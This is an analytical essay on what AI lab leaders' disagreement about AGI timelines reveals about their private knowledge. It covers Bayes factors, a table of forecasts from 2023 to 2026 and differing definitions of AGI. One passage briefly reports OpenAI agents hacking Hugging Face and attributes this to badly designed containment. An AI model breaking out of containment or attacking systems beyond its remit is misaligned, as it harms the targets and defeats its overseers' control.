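# Disagreement among AI insiders about timelines, and what it shows about private knowledge

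## The argument from insiders' disagreement

People who run and work at the leading AI companies disagree about when AI will match or exceed human abilities. Their forecasts have differed by years, and in some cases by decades. Because they disagree despite seeing systems and results that nobody outside can see, some observers infer that whatever insiders know privately cannot settle the question. The inference matters to outsiders because private knowledge is the usual reason for trusting an insider's forecast over one's own.

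A *frontier lab* is a company that trains some of the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind or Meta. A *timeline* is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability, given as a single date or as probabilities spread over dates. The level people name most often is *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans across most or all cognitive work, though definitions vary. Anthropic uses its own term, *powerful AI*. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* collects the company's descriptions of powerful AI as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, able to work alone on a task for days or weeks, and cheap enough to run in millions of copies.

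### What insiders can see

An *insider* here is someone whose position in a frontier lab, or contract with one, gives them access to its unpublished models, results or plans. *Private knowledge* is the information about AI progress that insiders have and the public lacks. Much of it eventually becomes public, so it is useful to consider the *information lead*, the number of months before outsiders learn what an insider knows today.

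Most obviously, insiders know about their lab's unreleased models. A lab has a model before it sells it, and it may never sell the strongest version. Insiders also know the results of training experiments, which are less visible from outside. Labs train many models to find out how performance changes as they add data or computing power, and the failures can be as informative as the successes. Insiders also know the lab's plans for computing power, including the chips on order and the data centres under construction, which limit how large the next few generations of models can be.

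The lab's use of AI in its own research may be the most important item for timelines, since AI that speeds up AI research could bring later systems forward. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, pointed out that a lab's employees could tell fairly easily whether AI had taken over its research and development. The public might find out late if the lab kept its best systems to itself. Outsiders can also miss the detail behind a public figure. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that AI was writing 90% of the code at his company, then added under questioning that this was true "on many teams". In the discussion under *AI #107*, a post on the forum LessWrong, readers had to work out whether his earlier forecast of that figure had meant Anthropic's code or the whole world's. Redwood Research noted that Anthropic's employees put the resulting speed-up of their own work at only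 20 to 40%. Someone inside the company could see how the two figures fit together, while most people outside heard only the 90% figure.

The common argument for deferring to insiders is that someone who has already used next year's model knows something about next year, so when that person gives a short timeline, others should move towards it. This is partly sound, because an honest and competent insider has all the public evidence plus some more, and an outsider who ignores the insider's forecast loses the benefit of that extra evidence.

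Outsiders differ in how much they defer to insiders. Simon Willison (2025), a software developer and widely read blogger, tends to ignore this kind of talk from labs that are raising money and trying to influence US policy. He made a partial exception for Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who expected powerful AI by early 2027, because Clark has long written an excellent newsletter. The exception was therefore based on Clark's public record, not on anything he had seen at work. In *A bearish take on AI, as a treat*, a forum writer recalled assuming that a select group was closest to the truth about AI, then deciding that "nobody knows what they're talking about".

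Redwood Research is a more careful example of refusing to defer. In autumn 2025 it put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at around 6%, while interpreting Anthropic's official forecast as about 50%. Redwood relied mainly on public evidence. The length of software tasks that AI could complete was rising along a steady trend, and Anthropic's date required progress far above that trend. Either Redwood lacked some fact that Anthropic had, or the two were interpreting much the same facts differently. An outsider cannot tell which by looking at Anthropic alone, so it is natural to look at what other insiders think.

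### The argument in premises

Set out in steps, the counter-argument to deference runs as follows.

1. (Comparable information) The leaders of different frontier labs have comparable information about AI progress.
2. (Sharp difference) Their timelines differ sharply.
3. (Convergence) Information that settled the question would have brought the people who hold it together.
4. So their private knowledge does not settle the question.

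If the leaders shared information that settled the matter, they would agree. They disagree, so they do not share such information. This reasoning is valid, or nearly so, but its premises need checking.

Premise 1 rules out the possibility that one lab has found a decisive result that the others lack. If one had, its leader would be right and the others merely uninformed, and their disagreement would show nothing about how good the evidence is. The labs need not have identical information, as long as none has a decisive item that the others lack. Philosophers call people *epistemic peers* when they have equally good evidence on a question and equal skill in judging it. Premise 1 concerns only the evidence. A separate section examines how equal the information really is between labs, and the section after that turns to colleagues within a single lab, who see the same models and so come much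 closer to having the same evidence.

The forecasts on record support Premise 2, but some of the disagreement they show may be only apparent. Two leaders who name different dates may mean different things by AGI, or may be saying what suits their company. The record from 2023 to 2026 comes first below, followed by a discussion of these possibilities.

Premise 3 is a claim about how people respond to evidence, and I think it is the premise readers are most likely to accept too quickly.

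The argument holds for people who start with open minds and interpret the evidence the same way. Whether it holds for actual lab leaders depends on why people with the same evidence can still disagree, and on what happened when researchers gave forecasters extra information and measured the effect. If all three premises hold, the remaining practical question is how useful private knowledge is to an outsider when the people who have it disagree.

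### A comment about Satya Nadella

An early explicit version of the argument appeared in a forum discussion. On 5 March 2025 Thane Ruthenis posted *A Bear Case*, which argued that no known way of improving AI models would lead to AGI, and guessed that AGI was 5 to 15 years off. The argument about insiders does not depend on the post's technical predictions, some of which have dated. Ruthenis doubted that existing methods would solve mathematics, and conceded that the other predictions might fail if they did. AI's mathematical results in 2026 have brought that much closer. A later reader of *A Bear Case* already thought most of it "directionally wrong at this point", though without much confidence.

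The argument came up when a reader asked why Anthropic and OpenAI were making such bold predictions. The reader suggested that the labs might privately agree with Ruthenis but be shaping the story for investors, might draw a different conclusion from much the same information, or might have evidence that outsiders lacked. The commenter who replied, apparently Ruthenis, gave some weight to hype but thought the labs mostly believed their own forecasts. The commenter dismissed the idea of secret evidence, saying that the labs probably had promising research directions and hopeful early results, but were competing too hard for money and attention to hold back anything spectacular.

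The commenter's next example was Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft. He counted as an insider because Microsoft had contractual access to OpenAI's technology, but he had recently pulled back from OpenAI and implied that he doubted AI would soon transform the economy. The commenter wrote that this puts "a sharp limit on how convincing their internal evidence can be". This argument applies premise 3 to one person. Overwhelming evidence should convince everyone who sees it, so a single informed sceptic is enough to show that the evidence isn't overwhelming.

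The commenter acknowledged that Nadella might simply be "a pathological AGI disbeliever", which would weaken the argument. The commenter added in a footnote that this seemed likely, since a search had turned up no sign that he believed in runaway AI progress at all.

Three terms from probability theory help in measuring how much this concession weakens the argument. A person's *prior* is the probability they give a claim before seeing a piece of evidence, and their *posterior* is the probability they give it afterwards. The *Bayes factor* is how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Multiplying the prior odds on the claim by the Bayes factor gives the posterior odds.

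Suppose a lab's unreleased model completes a month-long research project unaided. How far this should move someone's forecast of whether AGI will arrive within three years depends on the Bayes factor, which is how many times more likely the result would be if AGI were that close than if it were not. If the result would be about equally likely either way, the Bayes factor is near one and the forecast should hardly move, however impressive the result looks, but if it would be common in the first case and very rare in the second, the factor is large and the forecast should move a long way.

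Outsiders have some idea of Nadella's posterior but do not know his prior. If he initially thought AGI was close to impossible, he could have seen evidence with a large Bayes factor and remained a sceptic. His scepticism therefore limits how strong OpenAI's evidence can be only to the extent that the evidence could have changed his mind. A commenter who thinks it probably could not have done so has conceded most of the "sharp limit".

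It is also unclear how much Nadella was denying. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says self-claiming AGI is "nonsensical benchmark hacking"*, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that a company's announcement of its own AGI milestone meant little, and that the test was economic growth. Someone could believe every impressive report about OpenAI's unreleased models and still say that, because growth also depends on how fast businesses adopt a technology. *Microsoft's CEO Satya Nadella says he doesn't believe in AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, infers outright disbelief from another exchange with Patel, about what Microsoft would do if a rival owned a model that learned every job in the economy. But the post calls the statement of disbelief "subtle". Nadella's view is weak evidence against the labs' claims if he is a fixed disbeliever, and has little bearing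 on them if he only doubts the economics.

The replies under *A Bear Case* raised a different difficulty, about what the labs might know. The commenter had taken Claude Sonnet 3.7, then Anthropic's latest model, as a sign that nothing frightening was coming, because it fell far short of the rumours. Someone replied that the underlying model dated from very early 2024. Anthropic very likely had something better in-house, the reply continued, perhaps too expensive to serve to customers until new chips arrived, so a mediocre product was poor evidence about the best unreleased model.

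The suggestion that the labs held unpublished results on reinforcement learning was more interesting. In this method, a model attempts tasks and training reinforces whatever led to success. It works most easily where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding. In early 2025 it was driving rapid gains in models' reasoning. The reply's author saw "still no clues in public" about what would happen if a lab used vastly more computing power on it, and thought that AI companies probably had some.

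Another reader asked why outsiders could not run small experiments, fit a line and extend it. The reply was that this kind of training needs a supply of checkable tasks, which people may have to write by hand, and that no outsider knew what happens when training goes on too long with too few of them. The limit on what training can achieve might depend on the size of the underlying model, or on the number and quality of the tasks. It might even be impossible to spend $100 million on such training usefully. These unknowns matter for forecasting the effects of the computing build-out of 2025 to 2028.

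This is a better candidate for valuable private knowledge than a rumoured secret model, because it is specific and bears directly on timelines. Two things count against treating it as decisive. The first is that some of it became public. Interconnects' *How to scale RL* describes a paper that fitted curves to the first quarter of training and used them to predict the remaining three quarters, which is the kind of result the reply had found missing. The second is that nobody outside knew whether the private results supported shorter or longer timelines. Using benchmark data on OpenAI's reasoning models, Toby Ord of the University of Oxford estimated that a gain which takes 100 times more computing power when a model is answering takes about 10,000 times more in reinforcement learning. Ord concluded that further increases in computing power for reinforcement learning would soon be impractical.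 Whether or not the estimate holds for later models, a lab that saw such a curve early would have had a reason to lengthen its timeline.

### Three conclusions

If the argument succeeds, private knowledge does not settle the question. People tend to slip from that conclusion to one of two stronger claims.

One conclusion the premises don't support is that private knowledge is worthless, so that an outsider who obtained it would forecast no better. Ruthenis comes close to this in the post, claiming that the labs' timelines have almost nothing to do with what will happen. But two lab leaders might expect AGI in 2060 and 2040, see the same internal result, and move to 2045 and 2030. They still disagree by fifteen years, even though the result moved one forecast by fifteen years and the other by ten. An outsider who sees only the later dates can't tell that anything changed. The strength of evidence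 shows in how far a person moves from prior to posterior, whereas disagreement is the distance between two people's posteriors.

The argument supports a more modest conclusion, that private knowledge is not decisive. Such knowledge may still improve a forecast without settling it, but the evidence for that has to come from somewhere else, such as insiders' past success at predicting what their labs would achieve.

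The other stronger claim is that private knowledge matters less than priors. Insiders' disagreement alone cannot establish this, because any differences among people with exactly the same information must come from priors and interpretation, however much the information changed their views. Similarly, pupils who share a teacher can get different marks even if the teacher taught all of them a great deal. Showing that priors matter more would require knowing what insiders believed before they gained access, then comparing how much access changed their views with how much they already disagreed.

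## What the leaders of AI labs have predicted, 2023 to 2026

Leaders of frontier labs have made dozens of public forecasts since 2023, seldom about the same milestone. The table lists the main forecasts from ten leaders, grouped by company, with each milestone in roughly the speaker's own terms. *Superintelligence* means AI that outperforms the best humans in almost every field. The *singularity* is a supposed point at which AI advances too fast for people to understand or control it. A *large language model* (LLM) is the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which learns mainly by predicting text.

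| Speaker | Date | Milestone | Forecast | Probability given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Aug 2023 | Seems like a generally well-educated human in an hour's conversation | 2 to 3 years | None |
| | Jan 2025 | Better than almost all humans at almost all tasks | 2 to 3 years | None |
| | Feb 2025 | Like a new country of highly intelligent people | Possibly 2026 or 2027 | "Almost certainly" by 2030 |
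| | Jan 2026 | Nobel-level research in several fields | Within 2 years | None |
| | Feb 2026 | "Country of geniuses in a data center" | 1 to 3 years; within 10 years | About 50%; at least 90% |
| Jack Clark, Anthropic | May 2026 | An AI model fully trains its successor | By end of 2028 | Over 60% |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | May 2023 | Beyond expert skill in most domains | Conceivable within 10 years | None |
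| | Sept 2024 | Superintelligence | Possibly "a few thousand days" | None |
| | 2025 | Surpasses humans in every field | By 2030 | None |
| | Dec 2026 | The singularity | We are on its "eve" | None |
| Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI | Oct 2025 | Superintelligence | Possibly under 10 years | None |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | May 2023 | AGI | A few years, maybe a decade | None |
| | Jan 2026 | AGI | Within the decade | 50% |
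| | May 2026 | AGI | Possible within 5 years | None |
| | Oct 2026 | AGI | 2 to 3 years | None |
| Shane Legg, Google DeepMind | Oct 2023 | AGI | By 2028 | 50% |
| | Dec 2025 | Minimal AGI (typical human cognitive tasks) | By 2028 | 50% |
| | Nov 2026 | Minimal AGI | Before 2028 | 65%, provisional |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | Aug 2026 | Superintelligence that people can use | "In the next few years" | None |
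| Alexandr Wang, Meta | Nov 2026 | Superintelligence | "Arriving" | None |
| Yann LeCun, Meta, then AMI Labs | Oct 2024 | Human-level AI | Several years to a decade, perhaps much longer | None |
| | Jan 2026 | Human-level AI from LLMs | Never | None |
| Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft | Dec 2024 | AGI | Plausible in 5 to 7 years, perhaps 10 | None |
| | Feb 2026 | Does most white-collar computer tasks | 12 to 18 months | None |

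### The exchange at Davos

The clearest clash came in January 2026 at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Kahn (2026) reported in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is* that Amodei told an audience AI would replace the work of all software developers within a year and reach Nobel-level research in several fields within two. He also expected half of white-collar jobs to disappear within five years. Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, who appeared jointly with Amodei, described current systems as "nowhere near" AGI. He put the chance of AGI within the decade at 50% and said it would not come from models built exactly like today's.

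LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, said separately at the AI House that LLMs would never reach human-level intelligence and that the field needed a completely different approach. In his view, LLMs have succeeded because "language is easy". He pointed out that AI can pass the bar exam and write code, but nobody has a domestic robot or a car that can drive itself anywhere.

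Kahn grouped Hassabis with LeCun, since both doubted that today's LLMs would lead to AGI, and contrasted them with Amodei and Altman. On dates, though, Hassabis may have been closer to Amodei. In February, Amodei told Patel in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* that he had a roughly 50/50 hunch that a "country of geniuses in a data center" would arrive within one to three years, which puts his even-odds date at early 2029 or sooner. If Hassabis meant the end of 2030 by "within the decade", his even-odds date was about two years after the latest date in Amodei's range. But Kahn also reported that Hassabis put AGI five to ten years away, which means 2031 to 2036.

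Amodei's software forecast also sounds blunter in Kahn's summary than in Amodei's own account to Patel. Amodei told Patel that AI writing all the code is a different milestone from AI doing every task that software engineers do today, and that even the second would leave engineers with higher-level work. He complained that people had repeatedly misunderstood his coding forecasts by treating the two milestones as the same.

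### Whether scaling is enough

The leaders differ most over whether applying more computing power and data to current methods will be enough. Amodei has thought so since 2017, when he wrote "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". He argued there that only about seven things matter much, and that clever new methods matter far less. He listed the amount of computing power, the quantity of data, its quality and breadth, the length of training, a training goal that keeps working at larger scale, and two technical conditions that keep the calculations stable. He told Patel that he had seen very little since then that conflicted with this view.

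Patel objected that nobody had published a scaling law for reinforcement learning, the same gap that readers of *A Bear Case* had argued about a year earlier. Amodei answered that Anthropic saw performance rise log-linearly with reinforcement learning, as it had with *pre-training*, the earlier stage in which a model learns to predict text. Log-linear means that each doubling of training adds about the same amount to the score. He said this held on a wide variety of tasks as well as on mathematics contests. He did not give the curve, which matters because equal gains then require more and more training. Ord's doubts about reinforcement learning, described earlier, were about that growing requirement.

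Amodei also argues that broad training produces general ability. OpenAI trained GPT-1, an early language model, on a narrow set of fiction, and it generalised badly. GPT-2 was trained on a wide sample of the web and began to do things that nobody had trained it to do. Amodei recalled giving a model a list of house sizes and prices and watching it continue the pattern, in effect a crude statistical regression. He expects reinforcement learning to produce general ability in the same way as labs move from mathematics contests to code and then to many other tasks.

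Patel raised an objection from the computer scientist Rich Sutton. A person can learn to use a spreadsheet without billions of dollars' worth of data and specially built practice environments, so perhaps the models lack some core human ability to learn. Amodei agreed that this was puzzling but guessed that it didn't matter. A model starts from random numbers, whereas a human brain starts with structure from evolution, so he thinks of training as replacing some of evolution as well as some of a lifetime's learning. A trained model can also learn from the text it is given, which can run to a million tokens (words or pieces of words). A person would need days or weeks to read that much.

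Amodei thought these two kinds of learning "may just be enough" for the country of geniuses, though he wasn't sure. They don't include *continual learning*, the ability of a single model to keep learning on the job as an employee does. He saw a good chance of solving continual learning within a year or two, and thought AI could get most of the way without it.

He allowed about 5% for disruptions such as an invasion of Taiwan that destroyed its chip factories. He allowed another 5% for the possibility that AI would master coding but fall short at tasks without checkable answers, such as planning a mission to Mars, making a fundamental scientific discovery or writing a novel. That left a 90% chance of a country of geniuses within ten years. Since he gave a 50% chance that it would arrive in one to three years, the chance that it would arrive between three and ten years is about 40%.

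Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in *The Gentle Singularity*, an essay of June 2025, that "the least-likely part of the work is behind us" and that the insights behind OpenAI's existing models would take the field very far. He expected AI to produce novel insights in 2026 and thought robots might do real-world tasks in 2027. In a livestream that October, Altman and Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, announced a goal of building an AI research intern by September 2026 and a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. Altman said the company might completely fail to meet these targets. Pachocki said superintelligence could be less than a decade away.

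Anthropic's leaders also expect AI to speed up its own development. Amodei estimated in February 2026 that coding models were making the work 15 to 20% faster overall, up from perhaps 5% six months earlier, and he expected the effect to keep growing. Clark relied on the same trend when he told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* in May that, by the end of 2028, an AI system would more likely than not be able to make a better version of itself on its own when told to. He said that, "if anything, the speed will accelerate further."

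At Google DeepMind, Hassabis thinks that scaling is necessary but probably not enough. In an interview that Versolexis transcribed, he said the lab's effort was half scaling and half innovation, and that he would bet on needing both. At Davos, he said AGI might need one or two more breakthroughs. The gaps he named were learning from a few examples, continual learning, long-term memory, and better reasoning and planning. He told Kantrowitz, in *Inside Google DeepMind's AI Strategy*, that continual learning "has not been cracked yet". Hassabis lists it among the things AGI requires. Amodei agrees that it remains unsolved but thinks AI may do nearly everything important without it.

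Legg, who co-founded DeepMind and is its chief AGI scientist, gave a more detailed version of this view in October 2023. He told Patel, in *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, that models had rough equivalents of human working memory, in the text they were processing, and of slowly acquired long-term knowledge, in the numbers set by training. They lacked an intermediate kind, *episodic memory*, which lets a person hear a name once and remember it the next day. He expected that adding it would take a new design, because existing ones had no place for it. He also thought real creativity would require searching through many possibilities, as DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo did when it found a famous move that human players would almost never have chosen.

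Even so, Legg saw no "big blockers", and in the same interview he put the chance of AGI by 2028 at 50%. Someone who thinks AGI requires new ideas can still expect it soon if they expect those ideas to come soon.

LeCun's objection is more basic. He thinks an AI system needs a *world model*, an internal model of cause and effect that lets it predict the results of its actions, and that training on text cannot supply one. At Davos he said he could not imagine building *agents*, systems that act on their own towards a goal, without that ability. His new company hopes to learn world models from video. Some video models try to predict every pixel of the next frame, but LeCun wants to predict at the more abstract level of objects and concepts. In May 2026 he said that current LLMs were not intelligent at all, because intelligence shows in solving new problems without prior training (The Decoder,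 *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"*).

LeCun's timelines have been less unusual than his views on method. In a post on X in October 2024, he estimated that human-level AI would take several years, if not a decade. He noted that this roughly matched the "few thousand days" Altman had given for superintelligence a month earlier, since two or three thousand days is about five and a half to eight years. He added that it could easily take much longer, as things in AI usually do.

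### Meta after LeCun

Observers who contrasted a sceptical Meta with its confident rivals Anthropic and OpenAI were relying largely on LeCun, who was for years Meta's chief AI scientist and its best-known voice on the subject. He left in November 2025 to found Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs. He told his Davos audience that he left partly because Meta had decided to concentrate on LLMs and spend tens of billions of dollars on data centres for them. Kahn reported that LeCun's opinion of LLMs had made him unpopular at Meta. He therefore disagreed with the company's plans while he still worked there, but this does not establish how much he could see of its newest models.

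Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had taken a different view before LeCun left. In July 2025 he wrote in his essay *Personal Superintelligence* that superintelligence was "now in sight". That year he hired Wang, the founder of the data-labelling company Scale AI, to run a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. By October 2026 Wang was Meta's chief AI officer. *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026) reports that the company's finance chief had warned that failure would be "very, very bad in financial terms".

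Zuckerberg wrote in *The Future is for Everyone* that people would be able to use superintelligence "in the next few years". Mion (2026) reported on the essay on 10 August in *Zuckerberg lays out vision to put superintelligent AI in everyone's hands*. Most of Zuckerberg's argument is about who should control superintelligence, which he wants everyone to have. He describes AI that works for weeks or months on a scientific hypothesis, but he does not discuss the dispute over scaling and breakthroughs.

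Wang did give a reason in November 2026, after an Anthropic researcher announced that he had used Claude to help prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers dating from 1859. The Express Tribune's *Meta AI chief says superintelligence is coming* (2026) quoted Wang's reaction, "Superintelligence is arriving." Wang argued that if AI could help solve a problem that hard, the main remaining constraints were specialised knowledge, technical infrastructure and experiments. He thought AI might soon carry out AI research on its own and become "clearly superhuman" at improving itself. He also accused the industry of "lazy thinking" for treating superintelligence as inevitable, so he thought people still had some choice about its arrival. By the end of 2026, Meta's leaders sounded much more like Amodei and Altman than like LeCun.

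LeCun had continued to criticise Amodei from outside. In October he called him "completely deluded" in an interview in Fortune (Constantin, 2026, *'I think he's completely deluded'*). He was talking about the dangers of AI and Amodei's links to the effective altruism movement, so the insult is poor evidence about their timelines. In the same interview he discussed OpenAI agents that had hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. He said they were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and blamed badly designed containment. That is slightly at odds with his remark in January that he couldn't imagine building agents without world models, though he could reply that such agents do not plan in the sense he meant.

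### How far the forecasts have moved

Of the lab leaders, Hassabis has shortened his forecast the most. In May 2023 he told a Wall Street Journal event that AGI could be a few years away, maybe within a decade. At Davos in January 2026 he was still giving five to ten years. At Google's developer conference in May he said that humanity was "standing in the foothills of the singularity", and by then he thought AGI possible within five years. By October his range was two to three years, according to Kanchwala's *'It's Soon'*, which drew on a Wall Street Journal profile. "I'm updating nearer and nearer," he said. In nine months the far end of his range had moved from 2036 to 2029. His forecasts between those dates are less certain, because the profile put his earlier 2026 forecast at three to five years and other outlets reported longer ones.

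His colleague Legg has hardly changed his forecast in fifteen years. IBTimes UK's *Google AI Chief Predicts Artificial General Intelligence Will Be Achieved* traced his 50% estimate for AGI by 2028 to a 2011 blog post, and Fortune (2025) still gave 2028 as his median in April 2025. That December, in an interview on Google DeepMind's *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), he distinguished two milestones. He kept the 50% estimate by 2028 for "minimal AGI", which can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* reported that he expected "full AGI", which can also match exceptional feats such as devising a new scientific theory, three to six years later. Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026) reported that he had raised his estimate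 for minimal AGI and gave 65% as a provisional figure.

Amodei's dates have slipped slightly. In August 2023 he gave Patel a modest milestone, and warned that a model could pass it without being able to take over AI research or change the economy. Patel told him in 2026 that he had been right about it, but that Patel himself had expected such a system to automate much of white-collar work. For powerful AI, Amodei's hunch in 2024 was 2026 or perhaps 2027. In January 2025 he estimated two to three years, which meant 2027 or early 2028, and by February 2026 his range extended to early 2029. His outer limit also moved, from "almost certainly" by 2030 to at least 90% within ten years, although he offered the ten-year figure as the safer and weaker of two claims. He did not think the country of geniuses had already arrived, because "everyone in this room would know it" if it had.

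Amodei's later statements in 2026 stressed urgency but did not replace that range. In January he had written in *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) that humanity was "about to be handed almost unimaginable power". In September he and Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, both warned that something terrifying could happen within months (Ma, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei and AI whistleblower Jacob Coxon agree*). He told CBS News that the pace was a reason to slow down (*Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI is a "warning sign"*). He was now asking for a deliberate slowdown for safety, which he had named in 2023 as the main thing that could make his forecast wrong.

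Clark had expected powerful AI by early 2027. His forecast for the end of 2028 was about AI that trains its successor without help, so it is hard to say whether his timeline has changed.

Altman's forecasts have become shorter and vaguer. In May 2023 he and two OpenAI colleagues wrote that AI might conceivably exceed experts in most domains within ten years. By 2025 he expected it to surpass humans in every field by 2030, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *OpenAI CEO奥尔特曼：人类已经进入了"奇点"时代* (2026). In July 2026 he said that the singularity had more or less arrived (ABC News, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived*, 2026). On a podcast released on 6 December he said we were "on the eve of the singularity", which seems to mean that it had not yet arrived. Sanders (2026), in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*, noted that the term has no agreed threshold. Altman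 also said on the podcast that people would need to limit how fast and how far AI improves itself, so like Amodei he was asking for something that could delay what he predicted.

Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, was at first one of the more cautious lab leaders. He told The Verge in December 2024 that AGI was not possible on Nvidia's newest chips but was plausible within two to five more hardware generations, which might take up to ten years. He thought there was too much uncertainty to make confident declarations. In February 2026 he told the Financial Times that AI would fully automate most white-collar computer tasks within 12 to 18 months.

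Some of these forecasts can now be checked. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress and found that AI company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Progress they expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months. Superforecasters, AI researchers and the general public mostly underestimated the pace of progress.

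## Whether the leaders are answering the same question and saying what they believe

Each leader gave a date for a different target, and few gave a probability. Most also had a financial stake in the answer or a research programme that depended on it. Any of this could make them seem further apart than they are. Differing definitions can also hide a disagreement, as they do in one case.

### The targets

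Amodei has described his target in the most detail. In the definition that Redwood Research quotes, powerful AI can prove unsolved theorems, write extremely good novels and build difficult software from scratch. It can do anything on a computer that a remote worker can, including ordering materials and directing experiments, and it works at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. It doesn't need a body, but Anthropic (2025) added in a submission to the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy that it should be able to control robots and laboratory equipment through digital connections.

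Redwood turned this description into criteria people could check. It took powerful AI to mean systems that could run AI research and development with almost no human help, do nearly all of a company's remote scientific work in most fields, and do the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely. If AI obviously could do none of these at the start of July 2027, Redwood would count Anthropic's forecast as wrong.

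OpenAI's founding charter describes AGI in terms of "most economically valuable work". Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, point out that this leaves open which tasks count and how many make up "most". The answer could change the forecast date for AGI a lot, because plumbing and nursing are economically valuable and AI would need very good robots to do them.

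Hassabis defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. According to Kanchwala's article, Hassabis proposes testing for it by training a model only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. Hardly any human could pass this test, and an AI system that could do almost every office job might still fail it.

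Legg's minimal AGI has the lowest bar of the five, since it only has to do the cognitive tasks that most people typically do. LeCun's human-level AI must have a world model, so a system skilled only with language would not qualify.

Not everyone would rank these targets in the same order. A system might prove theorems and direct experiments for weeks, as Amodei's definition requires, yet be unable to load a dishwasher. In a related point about measuring progress, Sarma and colleagues argue that an AI system that beats people in 80% of domains may be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on what is in the other 20%.

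### The same future with different dates

Suppose two researchers, Ann and Ben, expect the same course of events. Both think AI will do most people's ordinary cognitive tasks in 2028, take over all engineering inside AI companies in 2029, outdo Nobel laureates in most fields in 2032, and be capable of a discovery like general relativity in 2034. Ann uses Legg's minimal definition and says AGI will arrive in 2028, while Ben uses Hassabis's test and says 2034. On a conference panel, Ann would look like the enthusiast and Ben like the sceptic, but no experiment could settle their dispute because they expect the same result from every experiment.

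The dates are invented, but the intervals are realistic. Legg expects full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI. Redwood Research thought powerful AI might arrive one to four years after AI companies fully automate their engineering, though the gap could be shorter.

The dates can spread further if some people are forecasting AI's effects on the economy. Sarma and colleagues distinguish the moment a capability first exists, probably inside a lab, from its wide deployment and from measurable effects on society. In their example, a computer scientist predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045, and both may be right. Productivity gains across whole industries came two to four decades after American factories adopted electricity. AI may spread faster, since ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months.

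Different definitions could therefore account for a gap of three to six years between two people who are both forecasting capabilities, and of 15 years or more if one is forecasting economic change. At Davos in January 2026, Amodei's and Hassabis's even-odds dates were about two to seven years apart. Differences in definition could be large enough to explain most or all of that gap.

Different definitions can make two forecasts look further apart than they are, or closer together. If deriving general relativity is harder than working at the level of a Nobel laureate, some of the gap between Hassabis and Amodei comes from Hassabis's stricter definition. Legg and Amodei, by contrast, seem to nearly agree. Legg gave even odds of minimal AGI by 2028, and Amodei gave even odds of a "country of geniuses" by early 2029 at the latest. But Amodei's target includes Nobel-level ability, which makes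 it much closer to Legg's full AGI. Adding three to six years to get from minimal to full AGI moves Legg's date to between 2031 and 2034, so on roughly the same target the two are at least two to five years apart.

### What the RAND review found

The largest effect of wording that Sarma and colleagues report comes from a 2023 survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues. The median date by which respondents gave even odds was 2047 for machines outperforming humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

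In the review's summary, Sarma and colleagues attribute this gap to deployment, because full automation requires both good enough AI and its adoption across the economy. In their chapter on forecasting methods, they instead attribute it to how the survey framed the question. They also define the earlier milestone in two ways, first as outperforming humans at every task and later as doing most human professions at least as well as a typical person.

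If deployment explains the gap, the researchers may have consistently believed that AI will become capable decades before it replaces workers. If framing explains it, many of them had no settled view for the survey to record. Sarma and colleagues note that rewording the question can move the answer by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same. Lab leaders have probably thought about their dates for longer than most survey respondents, so I expect wording to affect them less. Still, the 69-year gap is far larger than any gap between the leaders' dates, and it arose within a single survey, with no difference in private knowledge to explain it.

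Sarma and colleagues conclude that definitions drive only some of the disagreement about timelines. They write that much of it remains when definitions and information are held constant, even among people "working in the same organizations and looking at the same data". If they had shown this, that alone would nearly establish the argument from insiders' disagreement.

The review didn't show this. The claim is in its summary, and none of the chapters gives data or a source for it. The project could not have observed such people directly, because it used public literature and collected no data of its own. Language models (GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5) drafted most of the text, and human researchers directed, checked and revised it. They missed some errors. For example, the review calls LeCun Meta's chief AI scientist, though he had left months before it came out.

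Two results in the chapter on methods come closest to supporting the claim. In one forecasting tournament, subject experts and *superforecasters* (people with outstanding records on short-term questions) still disagreed substantially after months of structured discussion, but they were discussing the risks of AI and came from different backgrounds. In a 2025 survey, experts estimated the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a set of famous mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar prize, by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81%, and another quarter put it at 30%.

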